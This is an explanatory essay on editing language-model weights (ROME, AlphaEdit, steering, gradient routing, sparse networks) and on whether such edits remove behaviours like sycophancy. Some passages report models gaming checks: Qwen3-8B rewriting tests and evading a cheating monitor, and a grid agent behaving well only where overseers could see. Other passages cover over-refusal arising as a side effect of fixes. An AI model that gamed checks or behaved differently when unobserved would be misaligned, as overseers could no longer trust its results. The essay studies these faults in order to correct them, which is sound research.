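Most of the evidence about weight edits comes from work on facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced an influential method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which edits the feed-forward part of a layer. This part has two tables of weights with a non-linear step between them. The first table and the non-linear step compute a key from the subject's name, and the second table returns the value. ROME changes only the second table, so its effect is linear in the key, although the non-linear step may have separated some inputs before the edit acts on them.

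ROME doesn't use the simple formula as it stands. It also takes account of which directions other keys use, by means of a table *C* that sums *kk*ᵀ over the keys from a large sample of text. In place of *kₑ*, it uses *C*⁻¹*kₑ*, and the overlap becomes

*p*(*kₑ*, *k*) = (*kₑ*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*kₑ*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*kₑ*).

Suppose *C* has 100 on the diagonal for the first direction, 1 for the second and 0 elsewhere, so most keys lie largely along the first direction. The edited key is (1, 1) and another key is (1, 0). The simple formula passes half of the change to the other key, while ROME's passes about 1%, because it puts most of the edit in the direction that other keys seldom use. ROME's formula doesn't reduce the spread among the three colours, which use both directions equally.

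Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out the effect of applying this formula repeatedly. Each edit disturbs an original fact by the edit's change multiplied by its overlap with that fact, and these disturbances add up. Later edits disturb earlier ones in the same way, so the first facts inserted accumulate the most interference.

The team then measured the overlaps among 128 facts in 11 models, from the smallest GPT-2 to a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. Every layer of every model had some nonzero overlaps. Most values were close to 0, but a few were very large. In the first layer of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had an overlap of 1.00. Editing that layer to make French the native language of one would also make it the native language of the other. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac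 OS X 10.1" also had an overlap of 1.00.

Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails. Their formula shows that overlap between keys causes interference, but keys can overlap without superposition. A layer with thousands of dimensions has room for 128 keys at right angles, so these measurements cannot show that features outnumber dimensions. Two Russian dissidents and poets may have similar keys because they share features, such as being Russian, which would make the overlap a case of composition. The most striking pairs may also overlap because the two names in each pair have the same ending. ROME usually takes its key from the last piece of the subject's name, and in the first layer the model has done little to combine that piece with the rest of the name.

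They also report that overlap declines as models grow, which would mean that edits spread less in larger models. Their evidence is the kurtosis of the overlaps, which is high when most values are close to 0 and a few are far from it. Higher kurtosis suggests that a typical pair of facts overlaps little, but a few pairs can still interfere severely, as some do in GPT-J, one of the larger models.

### Spreading too far and not far enough

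A successful edit to one fact should also change the model's beliefs about facts that follow from it. If a model comes to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it should also believe that the tower is in Italy. Cohen and colleagues called these consequences *ripple effects* in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) and built tests for them. They found that prominent editing methods often changed the edited fact but not the facts that follow from it.

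Editing a model with ROME shows a simple case of this problem. The model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits. As with Henry and the unplugged phone, an edit that removed one belief but not the beliefs that depend on it would leave the model inconsistent.

*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted side effects mainly to correlations between the model's internal representations, which need not match the relations people see between facts. An edit may miss a related fact, such as the one about Italy, and change an unrelated one, such as the one about Vladimir. ROME's edits therefore often fail both parts of the earlier test for a particular belief, though an edit may have failed more because it was poorly chosen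 than because no better edit exists.

### What happens after thousands of edits

Researchers usually score edits on three measures. *Efficacy* is how often the model prefers the new answer to the old one, *generalization* is how often it does so when the question is reworded, and *specificity* is how often it still gives the right answer about a similar subject. For instance, if an edit makes the model say that Paris is in another country, the model should still say that Marseille is in France.

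Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, made 2,000 edits to Llama 3, in batches of 100, with several methods. One was MEMIT, a successor to ROME that inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Suresh and Hariharan later repeated the experiment for AlphaEdit, a method that tries to protect existing facts, and continued it to 10,000 edits. The results for the version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights, on a set of deliberately false facts, were:

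| Method and number of edits | Efficacy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 7.9% | 89.5% |
| ROME, 2,000 | 64.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT, 2,000 | 65.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit, 2,000 | 98.9% | 67.9% |
| AlphaEdit, 2,000 (repeated) | 99.3% | 69.0% |
| AlphaEdit, 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.5% |
| AlphaEdit, 10,000 | 69.4% | 52.9% |

A model that picked between the two answers at random would score about 50% on both measures. The figures after 5,000 edits therefore look more like those of a model that no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones than those of a model that has forgotten particular facts. Two other models never recovered. GPT-J's efficacy rose again to 97.8% by 10,000 edits, but Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether that was a real recovery or a flaw in the measurement.

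After 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 had taken in nearly every new fact but got far more neighbouring facts wrong than before. The overlap formula predicts the most interference between neighbouring facts, since similar subjects tend to have similar keys. On a second set of questions, where the unrelated questions were less closely matched to the edited ones, specificity hardly changed, although it was only about 32% to begin with.

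These scores may still overstate how well the methods work. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that many tests use the same prompt to make an edit and to check it, and that under more realistic conditions existing methods fail badly as edits accumulate. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, found that the ranking of methods changes with the measure and with how many facts an editor inserts at a time. Suresh and Hariharan also noticed that their edited models often wrote incoherent text while scoring well on efficacy. They suspected a fault in the released code but could not rule out that the editing itself caused the problem.

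### Protecting a list of facts

AlphaEdit tries to prevent side effects by restricting the form an edit can take. Fang and colleagues first collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, then confine every edit to the *null space* of these keys, the set of directions at right angles to all of them. Such an edit gives 0 when it acts on any of these keys, so their values stay the same.

Suppose a layer has three dimensions, the protected keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the key for the new fact is (0.6, 0, 0.8). The simple formula would pass 0.6 of the change to the first protected key. The protected version uses only (0, 0, 0.8), the part of the new key outside the plane of the protected keys, so both protected facts keep their exact values. It also enlarges the edit so that the new fact still receives the whole change.

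Protecting the listed keys can increase the change to keys that are not on the list. A key at (0, 0, 1) would have received 0.8 times the intended change under the simple formula, and now receives 1.25 times. If the new key were (0.995, 0, 0.1), almost inside the protected plane, the unlisted key would receive ten times the intended change. AlphaEdit limits this by penalising large edits, but then it may not fully insert the new fact. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes this weakness. If the new key lay entirely inside the plane, no edit could both insert the fact and protect the listed keys.

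### Why the exact null space disappears

In a layer with *n* dimensions, the null space has *n* − *r* dimensions, where *r* is the number of linearly independent protected keys. In the three-colour example, protecting green and blue uses up both of the layer's dimensions and leaves none in which to change red.

The same thing happens on a larger scale. AlphaEdit's list has 100,000 keys, far more than the layer has dimensions. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, note that such keys typically span every dimension, so any edit changes the layer's output for at least one of them. *When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers* (2026) counts the free directions in a different kind of model, which scores entries in a database of facts. The main setting had 256 dimensions, and for 15 of the 16 relations with at least 1,000 protected facts, no edit could preserve those facts exactly.

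AlphaEdit works around this with a cut-off. Fang and colleagues measure how strongly the protected keys use each direction, and treat a direction as free if the figure is below 0.01. The guarantee is therefore only approximate. Liu and colleagues measured the error as the total change in the values under the protected keys. In Llama 3 it grew throughout a run of 2,000 edits and was often larger than with MEMIT, which does not restrict edits to a null space. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the list of keys is also an approximation, because it is a finite sample of what the model knows. AlphaEdit computes its free directions only once, before the first edit, so they do not account for the keys it adds later. *EvoEdit* (2025) found that, as edits accumulated, the part of these later keys inside the supposedly free directions became several orders of magnitude larger with AlphaEdit than with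 its own method, which updates those directions during editing.

AlphaEdit's large advantage over ROME and MEMIT seems to come mostly from keeping edits small, which would explain why it does so well even if the guarantee fails. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that AlphaEdit protects only a few dozen directions in Llama 3. Switching off this protection while keeping everything else the same hardly changed the scores. Changing only the penalty on edit size, from very weak to strong, raised all three scores sharply.

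This suggests that facts share a layer whose keys fill every dimension, but very unevenly. A few dozen directions carry most of the activity, and each of the rest carries a little. An editor therefore has thousands of nearly unused directions to work with but no completely unused one, which would explain why a few hundred edits can do little harm while several thousand can ruin a model.

Yang and colleagues also tried lowering the cut-off, so that AlphaEdit protected more directions. Specificity improved, but efficacy and generalization fell steeply, because the keys for the new facts used the same directions as those for the old facts. Their own method penalises changes to each weight according to how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. It improved only slightly on AlphaEdit, with specificity in Llama 3 rising from 73.3% to 75.7% and efficacy almost 100% for both.

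Liu and colleagues prefer to protect earlier edits as well as the original facts, and to recompute the free directions from time to time. They report that their method still works after 10,000 edits. They also prove that, if the edits don't cancel one another out, protecting earlier edits makes the total change to the weights smaller, which fits with the finding that the size of an edit matters most. Better methods can evidently delay the damage for many edits, but small errors remain, spread over directions that other facts rarely use.

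### Finding a fact and changing it

The ROME paper uses *causal tracing*, a method meant to find where a model stores a fact, to choose which layers to edit. Given a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", causal tracing disturbs the activations for the subject's name so that the model no longer answers "Seattle". It then restores the original activations in a few layers at a time. If the answer returns, those layers must have been carrying information about the fact.

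Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) tested whether the layers that causal tracing identifies are the best ones to edit. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J had learned, then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at each of several layers. If causal tracing identified the best layers to edit, edits should have worked best where the tracing effect was strongest.

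The tracing effect did not predict how well an edit would succeed. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between the two was weakly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to 0. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits to layers 4 to 9 changed them.

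This may partly be a ceiling effect, since ROME's average success was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for the tracing results to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where the choice of layer explained much less of the variation in success. Tracing still added at most about three percentage points to the variation explained. It helped most in a task that closely resembled tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the correct answer even when the subject's name was disturbed.

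Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what another layer contributes, since each layer adds to a running total. Many layers could store a given fact, and some do. Tracing where a fact is stored is therefore different from finding where an edit can change the model's output. A successful edit in one layer is no evidence that the fact is stored there, just as turning off a lamp at the fuse box is no evidence that the light comes from the fuse box.

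This affects how much researchers can conclude when they locate a component for a behaviour and confirm their choice by changing it. A successful edit shows that changing those weights was enough to change the behaviour, but not that those weights had supported it. Localisation may still help if it estimates the effect of the same change that the edit makes. Shapira and colleagues chose their 1,000 weights by estimating what would happen if each were 0, and then set them to 0. That is a good way to find an effective edit, but it gives weaker evidence about where the model's deference had its basis.

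Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with helping to show that the end of the subject's name is important, and ROME does work better there than at other words. They tested short factual prompts on models of up to six billion weights, and they warn that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

### From facts to goals

The formula for spread applies to goals as well as facts, because it doesn't depend on what the keys and values represent. The method of choosing a key may not carry over, however. For a fact, ROME takes the key from the name of the fact's subject. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME to moral judgements, mainly in GPT2-XL, and took the key from the last token of the phrase describing the action, so each edit was tied to one phrase. A goal such as pleasing users has no such phrase, because the model may be able to pursue it in almost any conversation.

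If the goal has its own direction, however, an editor could use that direction as the key. Suppose every input on which the model flatters has a component of 0.6 along the direction for "this reply will please the user". Editing the value under that direction gives all of these inputs 0.6 of the change at once, even in situations the editor never considered, which is what the editor wants. An ordinary input with a component of 0.05 would get only 0.05 of the change. In this respect a goal could be easier to edit than a thousand facts, each of which needs its own change.

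Without such a direction, the editor would have to treat each kind of situation separately, and the side effects would add up as they do for facts. It therefore matters in practice whether a goal's many manifestations share a common basis. This difference also provides a way to test for a common basis. If a change fitted only to poems reduced flattery on poems, business plans and arithmetic, that would be some evidence that the three depend on something in common.

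It is harder to list what an edit should protect when the target is a goal rather than a fact. Facts about Marseille and Paris have different keys, but a prompt containing a weak poem may call for flattery, honest criticism and knowledge of poetry together, and one key can return only one value. Overlapping keys might also explain why the edit by Shapira and colleagues, which reduced deference to users, made models less willing to accept corrections from a textbook. If the keys for a user's claim and a textbook's claim overlapped by 0.7, any edit built on the first key would apply 70% of its change to the second. This is only a possibility, because Shapira and colleagues zeroed weights instead of applying the formula and did not measure the overlap.

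Goals may also lie in different parts of the network from facts. ROME and its successors change feed-forward layers, while the components that Haseeb and Tahir found in several misaligned models were attention heads. Hu and colleagues found more overlap in later layers than in early ones, which they attribute to the later layers' rarer and more abstract features. If the features behind a goal are also rare and abstract, an edit to a goal would spread further than an edit to a fact in an early layer. That inference again relies on kurtosis as a measure of overlap, and on results about facts rather than goals.

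There is some direct evidence that editing facts can change a model's standing tendencies. Suresh and Hariharan tested their edited models on prompts that a model should refuse and on harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous. Llama 3's score was stable for about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. Its reading comprehension score collapsed at about the same point, falling from above 0.8 to below 0.1 (out of 1) by the end of the run. The model therefore probably lost appropriate refusals as part of a general breakdown, not because refusal overlapped with any particular fact. They tested only after every thousand edits, so their results can't show whether editing a handful of facts could shift a model's refusals while leaving its other abilities intact.

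## Blocking a behaviour, removing its basis or training it apart

An edit that stops a model flattering its users may remove the tendency to flatter or only keep it from showing. In the second case the model is like Johnston's packed cup, whose packing stops it from breaking but leaves it just as fragile. Removing the tendency is more like toughening glass by heating it and cooling it quickly, which changes the glass itself.

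A language model's blocked behaviour can return if someone copies the weights and runs them without the developer's safeguards, trains the model further, or sends a kind of prompt that nobody tested. A model with no basis for the behaviour would have to learn it again first.

### Where the common methods fall

*Steering* adds a direction to a model's activations, or subtracts one, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese vector. It doesn't change the weights, so steering a model away from flattery masks the tendency without removing it.

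Steering can also produce a behaviour that a model would not otherwise show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case from Johnston, who called it *mimicking*. He imagined a sturdy gold chalice and an angel who would shatter it if anyone dropped it. The chalice would break when dropped, yet it is not fragile. Likewise, a model that flatters only while a researcher adds a flattery direction is not otherwise disposed to flatter. The comparison is imperfect, because the angel breaks the chalice without relying on any weakness in it, while the researcher relies on later layers that already turn activity along that direction into praise.

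Editing the weights is not necessarily more thorough than steering. Suppose a table of weights *W* receives the activations *k*, and steering removes the part of its output that lies along a direction *u* of length 1. The result is *Wk* − *u*(*u* · *Wk*). Replacing *W* with *W* − *uu*ᵀ*W* gives the same result on every input. The two models then behave identically, although only the edited one has lost something from its weights. Other layers may still write along *u*, and later layers still respond to it. Someone who knows *u* can restore the original table, which has millions of entries, with one number for each entry in *k*, or a few thousand in total. The edit therefore blocks the behaviour but leaves much of its basis in place, as packing glued to a fragile cup protects it without making it less fragile.

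Fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, but it may leave the old mechanism intact and train other weights to override it. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that bypassing an unwanted concept is easier than removing it thoroughly from the weights.

Fine-tuning can copy a mask, such as steering, into the weights. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten faults of small language models. The agents' best method against sycophancy steered a model away from the sycophantic direction, then trained it to imitate the steered version. This closed 26.4% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. When the agents could use self-imitation but not steering or several other techniques, the best method closed 18.7%.

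Deleting a component removes whatever part of the basis lies in it, along with anything else the component did, but leaves any part that lies elsewhere. Cloud and colleagues, citing Lo and colleagues (2024), report that models pruned to remove a concept could relearn it very quickly. They suggest that it may be very hard to identify the exact weights behind an ability after training.

| Method | What it changes | What it may leave in place |
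|---|---|---|
| Steering | Activations, while the model runs | All the weights |
| Fine-tuning | Many weights, slightly | The old mechanism, under an override |
| Targeted weight edit | One or a few tables | Other layers that produce or use the same feature |
| Deleting a component | Every weight in the component | Any part of the basis outside it |

### Testing whether a behaviour has gone

One test is to vary the stimulus. Chen and colleagues studied prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, and let their agents optimise for a single benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 2.0% on another, and made the model worse on a third. The training had changed the model's response to one kind of prompt but barely changed its wider tendency to obey hidden instructions.

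A more demanding test is to briefly retrain the model on examples of the ability it is supposed to have lost, then measure its performance on other examples. If the ability returns after a few training examples, most of its basis probably survived.

But retraining can create the ability it is meant to detect. C. B. Martin described a dead wire connected to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it, so touching the wire doesn't show whether it was live beforehand. Philosophers call such dispositions *finkish*. For networks, the remedy is to give the same retraining to a control model that never saw the relevant data. If the edited model regains the ability faster than the control learns it, the edited model must have kept something from its earlier training.

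Cloud and colleagues ran this comparison on models with 28 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. They wanted a model that did well on most stories but badly on those that mentioned forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the data. A conventional method, which fine-tunes a finished model to corrupt its internal representations of the unwanted text, produced the largest error on those stories, but retraining on 64 of them undid most of the effect. A model trained from scratch without the stories resisted retraining best.

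The result depends on the amount of retraining. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, retrain on about half a million tokens (pieces of text) for each removed subject in their larger experiments. They warn that with far more retraining, even a model never trained on the subject should partly learn it. Removal is therefore a matter of degree, measured by how much training it takes to bring the behaviour back.

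These tests are for knowledge, and testing for a goal would need a different version. Suppose a developer retrains an edited model on a few flattering replies about poems. If the model then also flatters business plans and agrees with incorrect sums, a common basis may have survived the edit. The control is essential here too, because narrow training can lead to emergent misalignment even in a model that did not misbehave before.

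### What a correction costs the rest of the model

Fully removing a behaviour is harder than blocking it in the situations that arise, because removal must leave nothing from which a little training could rebuild the behaviour. If the behaviour shares its basis with other abilities, removing it means changing weights that those abilities depend on. Cloud and colleagues call such abilities *entangled*. Their example is biology, where general knowledge includes much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon. They accept that removing one entangled ability may unavoidably harm another, and hope only for a better trade-off.

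Chen and colleagues' experiments give an idea of how much ordinary fine-tuning affects a model's other abilities. Their agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one fault at a time, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks, in models with roughly two to seven billion weights. The team rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's scores for general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. In its summary, Anthropic says the fixes came "without degrading capabilities".

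The paper's detailed results are less reassuring. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten fixes, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. Arithmetic scores fell by 10 points with the fix for *reward hacking* (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored) and by 5 with the fix for social bias. General knowledge stayed level or improved in eight of the ten cases. Every drop in instruction-following was within its margin of error, but the test could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. If the fixes had no effect and the measurements were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance about one time in a thousand. The measurements aren't quite independent, because the ten fixes used only five models and the same 200 prompts. Still, a modest real decline in instruction-following seems more likely than none.

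One agent's description of its method against deception suggests why such drops occur. People usually pressure a model to state a falsehood by adding text to a question. A model that learns to ignore the added text may also ignore a harmless request to answer in a certain format. The agent tried to prevent this with pairs of examples that differed only in whether the added statement was true, so that the model had to respond to the statement's truth rather than its presence. The team's reported fix for deception was still among the five with the largest drops.

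The paper also considers whether correcting one fault makes another worse. The main experiments could not detect this because each scored only one fault. The team therefore ran two more, on models with 32 and 72 billion weights, and scored ten faults together. All ten improved in 116 of 340 attempts on the smaller model and 141 of 227 on the larger. Other attempts involved trade-offs, usually small, and most often an increase in harmful assistance. The agents were trying to improve all ten faults at once, so the results show that the improvements are compatible, but a fix aimed at one fault might still affect the other nine.

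The larger side effect was unnecessary refusal. In the 32-billion-weight model, the best attempt overall scored 48.0 on the team's combined measure of safety, but it refused harmless requests more often than the original model did. The best attempt that passed the team's checks scored 21.6. The team did not test whether any of the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so it is unclear how far the faults were removed.

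### Routing what a network learns

All of these methods are meant to separate behaviours after training has mixed them. Cloud and colleagues introduced *gradient routing* to keep behaviours apart during training.

In ordinary training, the backpropagation algorithm works backwards from the network's error on an example to calculate a *gradient* for each weight, a measure of how a small change to that weight would affect the error. Training then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, so any example can change any weight. In gradient routing, the developer chooses a mask for each kind of example, usually a list of 1s and 0s, and the algorithm multiplies the gradients by it on the way back. A 0 stops the example from changing the weights behind that point, but the network still uses all its weights to produce its output.

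For example, suppose a network computes (*a* + *c*)*x*, both weights start at 0, and training on examples of flattery with *x* = 1 pushes the output to 1. The weights have equal gradients, so ordinary training moves both to 1/2, and deleting *c* removes only half of the behaviour. If a mask blocks the gradient to *a* on these examples, *c* moves to 1 and *a* stays at 0. Deleting *c* then removes the flattery and keeps whatever *a* learned from other examples.

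For the children's stories, Cloud and colleagues used this idea in three steps:

1. *Expand*: add extra neurons to some layers of an untrained network.
2. *Route*: train on all the stories, but on selected words in the forest stories, reduce or even reverse the learning of the original neurons in those layers.
3. *Ablate*: delete the extra neurons, then train very briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

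When the team labelled every forest story, training without those stories was still more robust than routing. When they labelled only some, routing did better, even though the unlabelled stories could change any weight. They call this effect *absorption* and attribute it to routed examples creating features in the extra neurons that also help with similar unlabelled examples. The network then makes smaller errors on those examples, so training does less to produce the same features elsewhere. Routing also worsened performance on ordinary stories, in proportion to how much data the team routed.

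They also routed 20 words related to virology in a language model with 700 million weights. At first, deleting the chosen region damaged predictions of general text more than predictions of virology text. After a short repair on general text and retraining on two virology examples, the error on virology text was still 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 for general text. Most of that gap remained when the team left out the 20 routed words.

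Another of their experiments comes closest to separating goals. An agent on a five-by-five grid could end an episode by reaching a diamond or a ghost, and the team wanted it to choose diamonds. The team could see which square it reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which squares they could check. An agent trained with a penalty for visits to ghosts that the team could see learned to avoid ghosts in those squares and to seek nearby ghosts elsewhere. The routed agent had two modules and a gate that mixed their outputs. After an episode the team could see, they updated only the module for the kind of square the agent had reached, and trained the gate to select that module.

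When the team could check 5% of squares, the diamond module alone did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much checking. The two tendencies seem to be really separate here, whereas ordinary training had combined them into one that depended on whether anyone was checking. But each module received the whole state of the grid and had to learn to navigate for itself, so the network learned the same skill twice. That takes little training on a small grid, but it would take a lot if the shared skill were using language.

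### Larger versions

Later researchers have tried to keep common skills in one place and route only what is specific. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) masks the updates to the weights instead of the signal passing back through the activations. This did less harm to the abilities the researchers wanted to keep, and when they applied it to every layer, it also kept more of the unwanted information out of the rest of the network.

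Roland and colleagues gave each subject a small removable module beside a large common core. A batch of text on a subject always updates its module, but updates the core only some of the time. Updating the core more often improves performance on the subject but makes knowledge of it harder to remove. On some batches of general text, a randomly chosen module is also active, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

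They scored each model by how much ordinary training would give the same performance, so a score of 0.61 on a subject means that the model does as well as an ordinary model did after 61% of its training. In a test on children's stories, the routed model scored 0.95 on topics whose modules they left in place, and separate models trained on filtered data scored 0.96. On general stories, the routed model scored 0.94 and the filtered models 0.96. On one topic, the routed model scored 0.61 with that topic's module removed, and a filtered model scored 0.65. These last two scores are well above 0, presumably because stories on any topic use much the same language.

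The team repeated the experiment with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, in models with up to five billion weights. The routed models closely matched the filtered ones. In a test at 800 million weights, the routed model resisted retraining about as well as the filtered models did. One routed model replaced five filtered ones, so it took a fifth as much training.

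Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied routing to a behaviour instead of a subject. They trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-weight model, on arithmetic puzzles in which it could cheat, for example by rewriting the test that checked its answer. An automatic monitor detected only one kind of cheating. The team froze the model's original weights and trained two added sets of neurons. Attempts that the monitor flagged updated only one set, which the team later deleted, while all other attempts updated both.

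| Training | Attempts that cheated afterwards |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | A majority |
| A penalty for detected cheating | About 26%, in a way the monitor missed |
| Two sets of neurons without routing, one set deleted | About 22% |
| Routing, before deletion | Up to 38% |
| Routing, after deletion | Almost none |

The routed model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training, matching the best alternative. Deleting the added neurons also removed kinds of cheating that the model had not taken up during training and the monitor had therefore never flagged. Since the monitor did not affect the reward, the model gained nothing by evading it. However, deletion can only remove what the added neurons learned. The model already cheated in 4.7% of attempts before this stage of training, and any basis for that cheating lies in the frozen weights.

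These methods require the developer to plan the separation before the network learns the behaviour. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move knowledge after training in a mixture-of-experts model, where a router selects a few of many blocks of weights, called experts, for each token. Hazardous text updates only certain experts, which the developer can later remove, and general text updates only the others. The method relies on the hazardous knowledge already in those other experts decaying, because general text does not reinforce it. But it freezes the attention layers and other shared weights, so any hazardous knowledge stored there would survive the removal.

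### Networks with most connections missing

Gradient routing requires a developer to decide in advance what to separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make a network separate its computations without specifying which ones. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to 0. The sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand, so each neuron had only a few connections, which discouraged the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

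They tested the models on 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it with the rest held at its average activity. These parts were about 16 times smaller than the corresponding parts of ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting them severely damaged performance on the task.

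The separation was still incomplete. The quotation-mark task used nine connections, but the four main components involved had 41 connections to the rest of the network. In harder tasks, concepts were often spread across several units that also had other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

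Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable systems. They also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with translators between the two sets of activations. When they changed a sparse model's representation of the opening quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the quotation with the other kind of mark. This method could help find a behaviour in an existing model, but the intervention is steering, which leaves the basis of the behaviour in place.

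### The engineer's choice

The three-colour example shows why separation is practical for a few behaviours but not for all. If a layer gains a third activation, each colour can have its own, and an editor can remove red without affecting green or blue. A layer that separated a million features in this way would need a million activations instead of a few thousand. In Roland and colleagues' larger models, each removable module was a tenth as wide as the core, which is a reasonable increase in size for four subjects. Gao and colleagues' sparse models come closer to separating everything, but few developers would accept the extra computation they need.

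An engineer who has not trained a fault apart from the model's other abilities can remove the fault and accept the side effects, or block the behaviour at run time. Accepting the side effects makes sense if they can be measured and the affected abilities matter less than fixing the fault. For example, losing a few points on instruction-following tests may be worth it to stop a model deceiving people. Accepting side effects is harder to justify when nobody knows which abilities overlap with the fault, because a short list of benchmarks will miss most of them.

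Blocking takes few resources and is reversible. The engineer can apply it only in conversations where the behaviour is likely, which confines any interference with other features to those conversations. It suits a company that runs the model on its own computers, but it offers little protection if the company publishes the weights, since anyone can then run them without the block.

A tendency to please users is also hard to separate out. Routing needs examples that teach the unwanted behaviour and little else, but helpful answers often please the user, so the same conversations may teach a model both to help and to please. If all of them were routed to a removable module, deleting it would remove much of the model's helpfulness along with its flattery. An engineer could route only the most blatant flattery and rely on absorption to draw in the rest, but would learn only after deleting the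 module how much ordinary tact it had also absorbed.
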